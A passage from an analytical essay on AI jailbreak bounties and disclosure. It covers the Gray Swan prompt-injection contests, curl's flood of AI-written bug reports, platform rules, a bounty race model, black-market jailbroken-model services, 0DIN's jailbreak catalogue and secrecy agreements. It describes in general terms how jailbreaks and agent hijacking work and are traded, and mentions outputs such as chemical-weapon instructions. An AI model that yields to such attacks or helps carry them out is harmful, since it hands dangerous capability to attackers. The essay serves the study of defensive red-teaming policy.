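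The contestants also had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan asked developers to turn off extra filters where possible, and contestants could fail repeatedly without risking a ban. But each attack had only one turn to work, so the contest could not measure attacks that build up gradually. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and say the results do not show how often attacks occur in the real world. A strategy that is common in the Arena because it scores quickly may be rare among criminals if it needs information they don't have.

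In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The $300,000 prize pool came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The contest is more realistic than the one in late 2025 because contestants attack agents in the software that companies deploy. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models on the public Arena have their guardrails on. The larger pool should attract more skilled people. But if Gray Swan still pays mainly by the number of breaks, more prize money makes it more profitable to reuse old attacks as well as to invent new ones.

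Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan has added beginner challenges and training certificates to bring in newcomers, but prize winners may increasingly be security specialists. That may suit a contest about hijacking agents, since real attackers also need technical skill, but it would make the Arena a poorer guide to what an ordinary chatbot user would try.

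## Floods of poor reports and the rules against them

Gray Swan's contests can handle more than a million attempts because software judges most of them. In an ordinary bug bounty, someone has to read each report, and language models have made convincing reports very easy to write. Programs then have to limit the work of triage, and most ways to do that also change who takes part and which reports get through.

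The best-documented flood hit curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its developers opened a bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and closed it at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) called the closure an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, the bounty had drawn almost 600 reports in over six years and was receiving three or four a week. Most did not describe a real security problem, but a team of seven handled them all. A single report could take from hours to several days and usually occupied more than one team member.

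Some reports described flaws that did not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one in which the faulty function, the debugging session and the crash were all made up.

curl tried milder measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. A form that asked finders whether they had used AI got honest answers for three or four reports. People whom Stenberg banned could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming worked to some degree, but not well enough.

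### What happened after curl stopped paying

Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, noted that reports fell substantially in February. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty, so some people may not have found the new form. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

The reports then came back in greater numbers, and they were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Between 15% and 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before AI-written reports became a problem. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes.

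Stenberg attributes the better reports to improved AI tools, rather than to the end of the bounty driving away bad reporters and keeping good ones. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". AI tools had become much better at finding real flaws and demonstrating them.

People also kept reporting serious flaws after curl ended its bounty. In October 2026, the project prepared fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including the first it had rated high since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). A bounty might have brought in more. Months before ending it, Stenberg had acknowledged that even lowering the reward would make curl less attractive to some highly skilled researchers. Reports of top-tier bugs increased when Google raised its rewards, which suggests that his concern was reasonable.

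Better reports increased curl's workload. A maintainer can reject an invented flaw once it's clear that the function doesn't exist, but with a technically correct report hundreds of lines long, the maintainer has to judge whether the problem matters. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received in one email in November from Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws. The project had asked to take part. Stenberg writes that the team classed five of the findings (11%) as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs, and found one completely wrong.

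curl had already tried closing its doors. It refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, warned that a month of saved-up reports might arrive at once when it reopened. Only seven arrived in the first week, according to Stenberg (2026), in the *Daniel's week* email of August 8, which was about the usual rate in May. Most people who might have reported something in July evidently didn't save it for August. They may have worked on other projects, lost interest or never searched, so closing the form seems to have prevented some reports instead of just delaying them.

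By October, the flood had resumed, and curl received about ten new reports a day for several days. From October 26, curl told finders to report all but its most serious flaws in public, where volunteers could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. An AI developer could hardly ask finders to post working jailbreaks in public.

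The workload also changed which reports curl accepts. In the same post, Stenberg promises to turn down more reports of flaws that hurt no users. Many of these come from AI models that try combinations of settings nobody is likely to use. The policy may be sensible, but the confirmation rates from April and November aren't directly comparable, because curl had become stricter in between. The work of triage can therefore affect what a developer learns even if its written rules never change.

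### What platforms now require

Bugcrowd cited a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks. Bounty platforms can't stop the poor reports by ending bounties, because bounties are their business. Oyama and colleagues collected the rules that platforms and individual programs introduced instead.

| Platform or program | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Reports must include a working demonstration and stay within the stated scope | May 2026 |
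| Immunefi | New researchers may send one report every 24 hours until one earns a payment | October 2025 |
| Cantina | Researchers pay a deposit for each submission, which Cantina keeps if the report is spam or low-effort AI work and refunds if it rejects a good-faith report | By 2026 |
| Code4rena | Researchers with a poor record of valid reports face stricter limits on submissions | By 2025 |
| Sherlock | Researchers receive no payout until they reach a minimum number and share of valid reports | July 2023 |
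| Bugcrowd | People who mass-submit low-effort reports face permanent bans | March 2026 |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | New researchers without a track record cannot submit reports | February 2026 |

Sherlock's rule predates the flood of AI reports, but it works in much the same way as the newer ones.

Requiring a working demonstration should stop most reports of invented flaws. It does less to limit the total number of reports, because AI can now write the demonstration too. Producing one was once a complicated part of a finder's work, but Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that it now takes "just a prompt or two". The rule may therefore burden people who don't use AI tools more than it burdens those who send the most reports.

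The rule can also exclude flaws that a finder cannot safely demonstrate. Oyama and colleagues describe leaked private keys that the security company GitGuardian reported. Reviewers closed the reports without a bounty because they wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys, which would have required an actual attack.

Platforms could use AI to sort reports, but a test of older models was discouraging. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, asked GPT-5 to separate valid from invalid reports in a set of public HackerOne cases. It recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. At those rates, if it sorted 100 reports of which 15 were real, roughly curl's proportion in April, it would remove about 25, including one real one, and leave people to read the other 75. Newer models may do better, though Stenberg says AI still struggles to tell an ordinary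 bug from a vulnerability.

### A race between researchers and attackers

Whether rules like these help the company running the program depends partly on what it loses when researchers leave. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a bounty as a race between expert researchers and attackers to find the same severe flaws. The software vendor moves first, choosing when to release its product and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. The experts and attackers see these choices and then decide how hard to search. Less skilled researchers look only for minor flaws.

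Only the first person to find a flaw gains anything. An expert who finds it first earns the bounty *p* and reputation worth *r*. An attacker who finds it first makes an illicit gain *W*, and the vendor then notices the attack and fixes the flaw.

Suppose there are *n* experts and *m* attackers, and *K* is the chance that a severe flaw remains after release. If everyone searches equally hard, each has a 1/(*n* + *m*) chance of being first. Searching harder than the average rival raises that chance, but the cost of effort grows with its square. To simplify the formulas, let the cost weight *c* be the same for both sides. Each person then raises their effort until a little more would cost as much as it is expected to earn:

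*expert's effort* = *K*(*p* + *r*) / [*c*(*n* + *m*)]

*attacker's effort* = *KW* / [*c*(*n* + *m*)]

Putting these efforts back into the race gives each attacker's chance of reaching a remaining flaw first:

1/(*n* + *m*) × [1 + *nK*(*W* − *p* − *r*) / (*c*(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1))]

The bounty *p* has a minus sign, so raising it lowers the attackers' chance of success. In this version of the model, the attackers' effort doesn't depend on *p*, so they search as hard as before. They lose more races because a higher bounty makes the experts search harder.

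For example, with ten experts, ten attackers, *K* = 0.5, *c* = 2, *r* = 10 and *W* = 60, raising the bounty from 20 to 40 lowers the chance that an attacker finds the flaw first from about 60% to 53%.

The vendor anticipates these responses and sets the bounty by weighing lower expected damage against higher payments. Gal-Or and colleagues find that when paying a bounty makes sense, a program raises the vendor's expected profit. They warn that poor or duplicate reports can overwhelm a real program, but they don't include the cost of reading reports in the vendor's profit.

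### When rules drive researchers away

Oyama and colleagues add that cost and a cost of taking part, which stands for all the new rules together. The cost of taking part might represent the hours spent building a demonstration, the money risked in a deposit, or the work of building a reputation. Experts join until the expected payoff for one more of them just covers this cost. Raising the cost therefore makes some leave, until the rest have few enough rivals for taking part to be worthwhile.

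Most rules against poor reports burden only the people who are trying to help, because attackers don't submit reports. Someone who plans to exploit a flaw doesn't need to leave a deposit with Cantina or convince a reviewer that the flaw is real. Identity checks are a partial exception, since some attackers may also have researcher accounts.

The paper's base case has ten attackers and a bounty of 20.46. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real programs. Raising the cost of taking part from 0.1285 to 0.1750 cuts the number of experts from 25.8 to 8.8. The remaining experts each search about 17% harder because they face less competition, but total effort still falls by 60%.

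The effect on the vendor depends on the triage burden, which is the work of processing the reports that one unit of search effort produces.

| Triage burden | Vendor's cost before the rules | Vendor's cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

With no triage burden, the rules save the vendor about 2.4 units in bounties but add about 3.6 in expected damage, so its costs rise by 1.18. The rules also reduce total search effort by about 5.6 units, so each increase of 0.1 in the triage burden adds about 0.56 to their savings. They break even at a burden of about 0.21 and save money above that level.

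The rules hurt a vendor more when it has more to lose from an attack. With no triage burden, the vendor's loss from the rules is 1.18 if a successful attack does 30 units of damage and about 11 if it does 100.

The platform may not notice that researchers as a group are finding fewer flaws. In the base case, each remaining expert's chance of being first to find a severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so a platform that tracks the average researcher's success would see an improvement.

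These results assume that the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. In the base case, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the rules. It can reduce the number of researchers and reports by lowering the bounty, which also saves money on the reports it still receives. The rules make it more expensive to attract any given number of experts. At a triage burden of 0.2, for instance, the vendor responds to the rules by raising its bounty from 17.3 to 19.7, yet the number of experts still falls from 15.0 to 6.3 and total costs rise from 14.56 to 14.99. Once the burden reaches about 0.30, the best bounty attracts nobody, so the rules make no difference.

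Oyama and colleagues make an exception for programs that are so easy to join that researchers take part even for a bounty of zero. The vendor can't reduce their number by lowering the bounty, so extra rules can help. curl fits this exception well, because it has paid nothing since February 2026 and gets more reports than ever. Stenberg wants a reporting system that can limit how often people submit and how new their accounts may be, which makes sense because curl can't lower its bounty any further.

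The model also leaves out the main purpose of the rules, which is to remove junk reports. All its reports come from experts who are really searching, and each costs the same to process. A filter that removed only junk would save on triage without losing any flaws, as Oyama and colleagues point out, but it would have to reject very few genuine reports. The base case also assumes that attackers win most races. When the paper lowers the share they win to between 5% and 50%, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, so the rules save money at lower triage burdens.

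### Which jailbreaks the rules would favour

AI developers have limited the number of jailbreak reports mainly by admitting only selected people to their paid programs. A developer that opened a paid program to everyone would probably need some of the platforms' rules, which would affect some jailbreaks more than others.

Jailbreaks are often easier to reproduce than software flaws, because staff can paste in the prompt or have a program run it many times. It is harder to judge whether the model's answer would really help someone cause harm. For weapons questions that takes a specialist, so the jailbreaks developers most want to hear about could also take the most work to triage.

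A proof requirement favours attacks that fit in a single prompt, which staff can check quickly. An attack that spreads a project over many harmless-looking conversations is much harder to document, and perhaps no single answer in it looks like a success. If a single-prompt attack takes 15 minutes to check and one of these longer attacks takes four hours, a reviewer with 40 hours a week could check 160 of the first kind or ten of the second. Reviewers who are judged by how many reports they close have a strong reason to put off the longer attacks, even if the developer's rules treat both kinds equally.

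Reputation thresholds favour established participants, who on most platforms earned their reputation by finding software flaws. The Melbourne lawyer who was the top performer on the original Arena might not have had such a record, and a threshold like the one at Node.js would exclude someone without one before anyone looked at the jailbreak. At Google, newcomers found most of the additional bugs after the 2024 pay rise, so excluding them can mean missing bugs.

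Reputation can also affect decisions where no rule mentions it. When Zheng and colleagues compared very similar HackerOne reports that had received different verdicts, finders with higher reputations tended to get better verdicts. The difference may partly reflect details that the comparison missed, such as how well a finder answered follow-up questions. But unusual jailbreaks are likely to be borderline cases, because reviewers have few earlier examples to compare them with. An unknown finder would be at a disadvantage in those cases.

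Deposits discourage finders who are unsure how a reviewer will see their report. If the deposit were $50, a finder who sees a 2% chance that the reviewer will dismiss the report as low-effort would expect to lose $1, while one who sees a 40% chance would expect to lose $20. The second finder might have a worthless report, or a strange new attack that is hard to explain.

A cap like Immunefi's probably distorts the mix of jailbreaks developers see less than the other rules do. One report a day is enough for someone with a single good strategy, so the cap mostly restricts people who send many variants. It works less well against someone who opens many accounts.

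None of these rules prevents finders from using the same AI tools. Stenberg says curl gets duplicates because several people run the same tools on its code. If jailbreak hunters also rely on a few popular models to write their attacks, a developer will mostly see the kinds of attack those models tend to produce.

### When a reported attack still works

One important assumption of the race model, that finding a flaw leads to its repair, fits jailbreaks badly because attackers can often adapt a reported jailbreak and use it again.

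In the base case, expected damage rises by 3.6 units because attackers find almost every severe flaw that the departing researchers would have found. If a report prevented only half as much damage as it does in the model, losing those reports would add only about 1.8 units, less than the 2.4 units that the vendor saves in bounties. The rules would then save money even if triage were free. This estimate is rough because it holds the bounty and everyone's effort fixed, and a vendor that knew its repairs were only partly effective would probably have offered a smaller bounty from the start.

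Other differences make losing a report worse. People can use a jailbreak quietly for months, so a missed attack could do much more harm than it does in the model. A jailbreak report can also help a developer block related attacks that nobody has reported, a benefit the model doesn't include.

Attackers also face some obstacles that the model leaves out. Someone who wants to misuse a company's AI usually has to use the company's service, so the company can make attacks harder by banning accounts or checking identities. A software vendor has little control over attackers who study a copy of its program at home. Bounty hunters who work on the AI company's ordinary service face the same bans and checks as attackers, unless the company gives them separate access.

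Oyama and colleagues suggest a test that a vendor can apply without knowing how hard attackers are searching. The vendor multiplies the drop in valid severe reports by the cost of one successful attack. The rules have helped if they saved more than that on triage and bounties. A developer can count jailbreak reports, but it would have to guess the cost of attacks it may never detect. The test also assumes that each lost report allows at most one successful attack, but many people can use the same jailbreak.

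## Attacks that are sold, published or withheld

Models of bug bounties usually treat researchers and attackers as separate groups, but someone who has just found an attack can still choose a side. They can report a jailbreak, sell it, publish it, use it or keep it to themselves. A finder who cared only about personal gain would report it if

*qB* + *R* > *V*

Here *B* is the bounty, *q* is the chance of receiving it, and *R* is what the report adds to the finder's reputation. *V* is the best outside offer minus the cost of any legal risk. Oyama and colleagues similarly subtract the risk of getting caught from the attacker's gain in their model.

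Anthropic and OpenAI both offered bounties of $25,000 in 2025. If a finder has a 30% chance of being paid, the bounty is worth $7,500 to them, and if reputation adds another $1,000, reporting is worth $8,500. Suppose a buyer offers $20,000 for the same jailbreak, but the finder sees only a 50% chance that the buyer will pay and puts the cost of the legal risk at $5,000. Selling is then worth $5,000, which is less than reporting.

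| Situation | Reporting | Selling | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $8,500 | $5,000 | Report |
| The chance of receiving the bounty falls to 15% | $4,750 | $5,000 | Sell |
| The buyer is 90% likely to pay | $8,500 | $13,000 | Sell |
| A secrecy clause removes the gain in reputation | $7,500 | $5,000 | Report |

The bounty is higher than the buyer's offer in every row, but in two rows the finder would earn more on average by selling, because the bounty might not be paid. A rival may have reported the attack first, the attack may have failed on one question, or the developer may have graded it harshly. Raising the chance of payment from 30% to 60% would increase the finder's average payout as much as doubling the bounty.

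Most people would presumably not sell a weapons jailbreak to a criminal at any likely price. For them, *V* is the value of publishing the attack or keeping it private.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists payments of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. If a skilled red-teamer needs about 50 hours to find one, the top payment works out to $520 an hour, or an expected $156 an hour if the chance of success is 30%. This rate matters mainly to people deciding whether to start. Someone who already has a jailbreak can't recover the hours spent, so the choice to report, sell, publish or withhold it depends on what each option pays from then on.

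### What buyers pay for software exploits

The best evidence on outside offers comes from the market for software exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and the most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Brokers buy these exploits from the people who find them and resell them, often to governments.

One broker, Zerodium, published a price list, but such lists are an uncertain guide to the market. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, cites a vulnerability research firm whose prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. If those were what the firm charged customers, finders may have received much less. The study adds that the buyer can often decide what to buy and for how much, however long the exploit took to find. Actual sales are harder to document than price lists.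 In one known case, a Russian hacker sold an Adobe Flash exploit to the surveillance company Hacking Team for $45,000.

For *Economic factors of vulnerability trade and exploitation*, Allodi (2017) used a fake identity to join a prominent Russian cybercrime forum, whose administrators check applicants' backgrounds, and collected its trades and prices from 2010 to 2017. Exploits there cost about as much as legitimate programs paid for flaws, or more. Prices were rising, and criminals could attack far more cheaply by renting an exploit than by buying one.

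Allodi measured how quickly exploits appeared on the forum after the flaws behind them became public. A novelty rule would normally pay nothing for a public flaw, so someone who sells an exploit for one hasn't necessarily turned down a bounty. The findings therefore don't show that criminals outbid bounties for the same exploits.

The open trade in such exploits later shrank, according to the security company Trend Micro's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, which covers flaws that already have a fix. Trend Micro saw fewer advertisements on underground forums and suggested several causes, including higher bounties and distrust of new sellers. Many sellers had switched to selling access to systems that had already been broken into, which was more profitable. But Trend Micro also thought that some exploit sales had moved to more exclusive places, so sales may have fallen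 less than advertisements did.

### How long a secret keeps its value

Buyers pay more for an exploit that will keep working. Ablon and Bogart had data on about 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, around 40% of which were still secret. On average, a zero-day lasted 6.9 years before it became public. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

The chance that someone else would find the same flaw was also low. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported the study's rates as 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

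These figures probably overstate how safe a secret is. The study could count another discovery only if it became public, so it missed anyone else who found the flaw and kept quiet. BASIC, a British think tank, criticised the 5.7% rate as too low for a similar reason. It also pointed out that the median life was 5.07 years, that the count began before some exploits were ready to use, and that some dates came from people's memories.

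If rediscovery is the only danger, the owner of a software flaw who expects $7,500 from a report loses about $65 of that by waiting 90 days, and about $430 by waiting a year. Even if the true rediscovery rate were several times higher, the owner could afford to wait.

Jailbreaks should lose value faster than software exploits. Criminals can sell exploits for software flaws that already have a fix because many users are slow to install it, but a developer that hosts its own model can change the filters for everyone at once. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an exception.

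Anthropic says it can often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days. Training a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one or two hours, though deployment can add days, and a deeper weakness may take months to fix. In one test, the company generated variations on attacks from the first half of its red-teaming data and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, people who took part in both halves may have kept using the same techniques, so the test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

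Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that a jailbreak stops working or that someone else reports it. A report worth $7,500 today would have an expected value of about $2,000 after six months, so the finder has a good reason to report, sell or publish the jailbreak soon. A jailbreak that nobody uses or describes may last longer, though, because the developer has no examples of it to train on.

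### Proving that an attack works

Buyers want to judge a secret before they pay for it, but a seller who reveals enough for them to judge it properly has given the secret away. Oyama and colleagues credit Böhme with establishing that people can trade information about flaws, though the market for it has structural failures.

Buyers on criminal forums have no reliable way to check how many times a seller has already sold an exploit. *Dark deals* (Pavlovskaia and Belousov, 2024) lists this number among the main influences on exploit prices, along with the importance of the target, whether anyone else offers the exploit, and the seller's reputation. Its slides include a seller who wanted $100,000 for a Microsoft Office exploit. The seller insisted on escrow, in which a third party holds the money until delivery, and might have sold to only one buyer for the right price. The price later fell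 to $75,000, and after a month there was still no buyer. The exploit may have been fake or overpriced, but buyers could not tell.

A market in flaws can also benefit its participants while harming everyone else. According to Oyama and colleagues, Kannan and Telang show that an unregulated market can do worse than coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker and delays publication until there is a fix. This could happen, for example, if a broker sells early warnings to subscribers, because a subscription is worth more the longer everyone else stays exposed.

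A bounty leaves the risk with the finder, who has to hand over the whole attack and then trust the developer to pay. Ozment's auction, in which the reward rises until someone reports, would help set the price, but the finder would still have to trust the developer. A developer that runs a bounty for years has a reputation to protect, which an anonymous forum member mostly lacks.

Jailbreak sellers have one advantage over exploit sellers: they can demonstrate an attack without revealing how it works. The buyer chooses a few forbidden questions, and the seller returns the model's answers. The buyer still has to decide whether the answers are correct and how much the jailbreak would help, which is hard for a novice. Even experts lack a common scale for rating jailbreaks. When Anthropic published its draft severity ratings in 2026, it noted that the industry had no agreed way to describe how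 serious a jailbreak is.

### What criminals have paid for jailbroken models

A seller can avoid revealing the method at all by running the model and charging for access. The best price data on such services come from Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, who studied 212 malicious applications built on language models and found only 14 that were commercial services. These are some of the prices the services advertised in 2023:

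| Service | Price | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Unknown |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Unknown |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | Jailbreak prompts |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Uncensored model |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Uncensored model |

An uncensored model answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. Lin and colleagues classed five of the 14 services as relying on uncensored models and three as relying on jailbreak prompts.

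WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months, slightly more than the top bounty for a universal jailbreak in 2025. Those earnings are weak evidence of what a jailbreak is worth, because nobody knows whether WormGPT used one. Some of its customers may have received nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never got access to any of them, and forum users complained of similar experiences. Other sellers offered free trial copies.

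Free alternatives limit what any of these services can charge. *Malla* found far more free projects than paid services. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found skilled users sharing instructions for running uncensored models at home as an alternative to the commercial services. Criminals therefore have little reason to pay for a jailbroken model unless it is much better than one they can run for free. The difference in quality may be small for a phishing email but large for a difficult cyberattack.

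People who misuse models can also learn to jailbreak them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite one report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and another that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show demand for jailbroken models but don't establish what a jailbreak would sell for.

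There is therefore little evidence that jailbreaks sell for high prices. The documented prices are mostly for monthly subscriptions from 2023, when the models were much weaker, and they cover help with malware and phishing, not weapons. A private sale to a government or criminal group could easily stay hidden, so the lack of evidence does not rule out expensive deals.

Anthropic pays outside firms to look for black markets in jailbreaks. If it found that universal jailbreaks were worth more than its bounty, it might raise the bounty. But it thinks someone is unlikely to build a weapon using a jailbreak bought on a black market. The seller would have to find the jailbreak well before bounty hunters and public jailbreakers did, and sell it only to people who would not reveal it. The buyer would also risk detection.

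The second condition is an obstacle for anyone who sells the method itself, because each buyer could report it. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40% with ten buyers and 92% with 50. A subscription service avoids this risk because its customers never see the jailbreak, but it has to send all their requests through accounts that the developer can monitor and ban.

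Outside offers probably affect some kinds of jailbreak more than others. Biological weapons jailbreaks can earn a large bounty and have few plausible buyers. Fraud and malware jailbreaks have many more potential buyers and seldom earn a bounty. The same person might therefore report a biological weapons jailbreak but sell a fraud jailbreak. Even if people found both kinds equally often, a developer that counted its reports would underestimate how often they find fraud jailbreaks.

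### Mozilla's 0DIN

People who find jailbreaks can legally sell them to at least one buyer besides the developers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, founded 0DIN in 2024 to pay people who find jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data in AI models. The payment depends on the flaw's severity and impact. 0DIN uses the findings in a scanner that lets companies test their own systems with more than 400 attacks.

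Like an exploit broker, 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' products and earns money from what it learns. But its customers use the attacks to find weaknesses in their own defences. A scanner needs attacks it can run automatically on many models, so 0DIN probably has more use for a reusable template than for a long conversation that a person has to steer.

Most bounties pay for an attack only once, but 0DIN has a reason to keep old ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes how 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. The number that worked fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5.

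These counts are encouraging for Anthropic, but Hall gives neither the size of the catalogue nor the severity of the attacks. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so some of the final drop may come from the shorter test. And since 0DIN sells a scanner, it benefits if readers believe that old jailbreaks remain a threat. Still, the finding that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release is useful evidence, and novelty rules discourage reports of this kind.

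### Choosing publicity over payment

Many jailbreakers publish their attacks for free. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, and a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Pliny the Liberator posted a jailbreak on X almost immediately instead of submitting it privately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025).

Publishing a jailbreak brings immediate credit, and no company can reject it. A finder who values the attention at $5,000 would rather publish than take a 15% chance at a $25,000 bounty, which is worth $3,750 on average. Others share jailbreaks for entertainment. Sridhar and Ng concluded that bounty hunters care about more than money, and this may be even more true of people who have built an audience by breaking models in public.

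Developers can read a published jailbreak, unlike one that is sold or withheld. Anthropic's contractors watch public forums as well as black markets, so the company may learn about an attack that never reaches its bounty. Publication does give the developer less time to respond, because anyone can use the attack before there is a fix. Public techniques will also still look rarer in the bounty's records than they are.

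Secrecy rules push some people towards publishing their jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from describing even jailbreaks that the company has fixed, unless it consents. OpenAI's biology bounty is similarly strict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say jailbreakers must either keep their findings secret indefinitely or publish them on X, as many do. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, told them she could not see why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially without a guarantee of payment.

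In a Hacker News discussion of the GPT-5.5 bounty, one commenter was interested in the work but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." A few forum comments can't show how many capable people stayed away, since those who were happy to sign had little reason to complain.

Finders can avoid a strict secrecy agreement, but they usually give up a reward by doing so. Anthropic's public program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement, lets finders publish after coordinating the timing, and allows them to tell other developers about the attack, but it pays nothing. Anthropic's weapons bounty pays well but requires secrecy. Neither program suits a finder who wants both money and credit, although Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish ordinary security flaws.

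The right to tell other developers matters because one jailbreak can work on many companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the private bounties leave it unclear whether someone who has reported an attack to one company may warn another. Someone whose attack works on four companies' models might therefore earn one bounty and leave the other three companies uninformed.

Some finders try to report attacks without success. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's feedback buttons let users flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. For these finders, both *q* and *R* are close to zero, so almost any outside offer looks better.

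Barton-Cooper did not release his prompt publicly, but he shared it with the developers he could reach. He published the results of testing it on 23 models, with only a general description of the techniques, which earned him some credit without giving attackers a working method. Pliny had independently developed a jailbreak with similar techniques, so keeping one person's prompt secret may not protect anyone for long. Ablon and Bogart found that independent rediscovery was rare for zero-days, but I expect it to be more common for jailbreaks because jailbreakers often combine the same well-known methods.

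Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix. For the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once, and pay bounties from a shared fund. Reporting a jailbreak that works on many models could then pay much more. The organisation would also hold a single collection of the most dangerous attacks, which it would have to protect from theft.

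Legal risk can discourage both reporting and publishing. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and the developer's promise not to sue may not cover it. In July 2026, a judge ordered an iPhone exploit offline in a lawsuit that accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets (Chawake, 2026, *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*). Someone who finds a jailbreak alone is in a different position because that case involved alleged theft, but the prospect of a lawsuit may still deter people who can't afford a lawyer.

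### Pliny's withheld technique

In July 2026, Pliny reportedly said that he was withholding a technique that worked on all models, and referred to "model bans". He most likely meant the June export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls a few days after the models' release and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to ITWeb's *Fix this code* (2026).

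The evidence suggests that the government's order was prompted by a narrow technique that involved asking the model to repair flaws in a particular body of code, rather than by the jailbreak Pliny had published, which Hall blames. Anthropic describes the technique in a statement that Willison quotes, and Moussouris described the researchers' method similarly in a post that Willison links.

Pliny could learn from the order even without being responsible for it. Someone who publishes jailbreaks so that people can have unrestricted models would defeat their own purpose if the government responded by taking a model away from everyone. The threat of a ban therefore makes publishing less attractive to them, possibly less attractive than keeping quiet.

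It may also lower the value of reporting. The technique behind the June order came from Amazon's researchers rather than from a viral post, so a finder could reasonably fear that a private report would also reach the government. A report that leads to a fix also removes the access that this kind of jailbreaker wants to preserve. A larger bounty would do little to persuade someone with these motives.

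Outsiders have reason to be cautious about Pliny's claim. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak failed completely on the newer Anthropic models he tested, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* found universal jailbreaks in only two of four leading models. A technique that worked on every model would therefore be exceptional. Pliny's record of breaking many models in public makes the claim more credible, but he can also gain attention from it without proving anything. He could support the claim without revealing his method by letting a trusted tester choose the questions and check the answers.

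If the technique exists and Pliny has told nobody about it, it does not appear in bounty reports, public forums or 0DIN's catalogue. Developers could then learn of it only by finding it themselves or by noticing its use in their own traffic.

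## Comparing bounty reports with attacks found in other ways

A developer can look for attacks its bounty misses by comparing the reports with attacks from other sources. It can hire specialists to break its models, build software that attacks them automatically, or search its own traffic for misuse. Each of these sources also misses some attacks, so the comparison is most useful when they miss different ones than the bounty does.

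### Testers with special access

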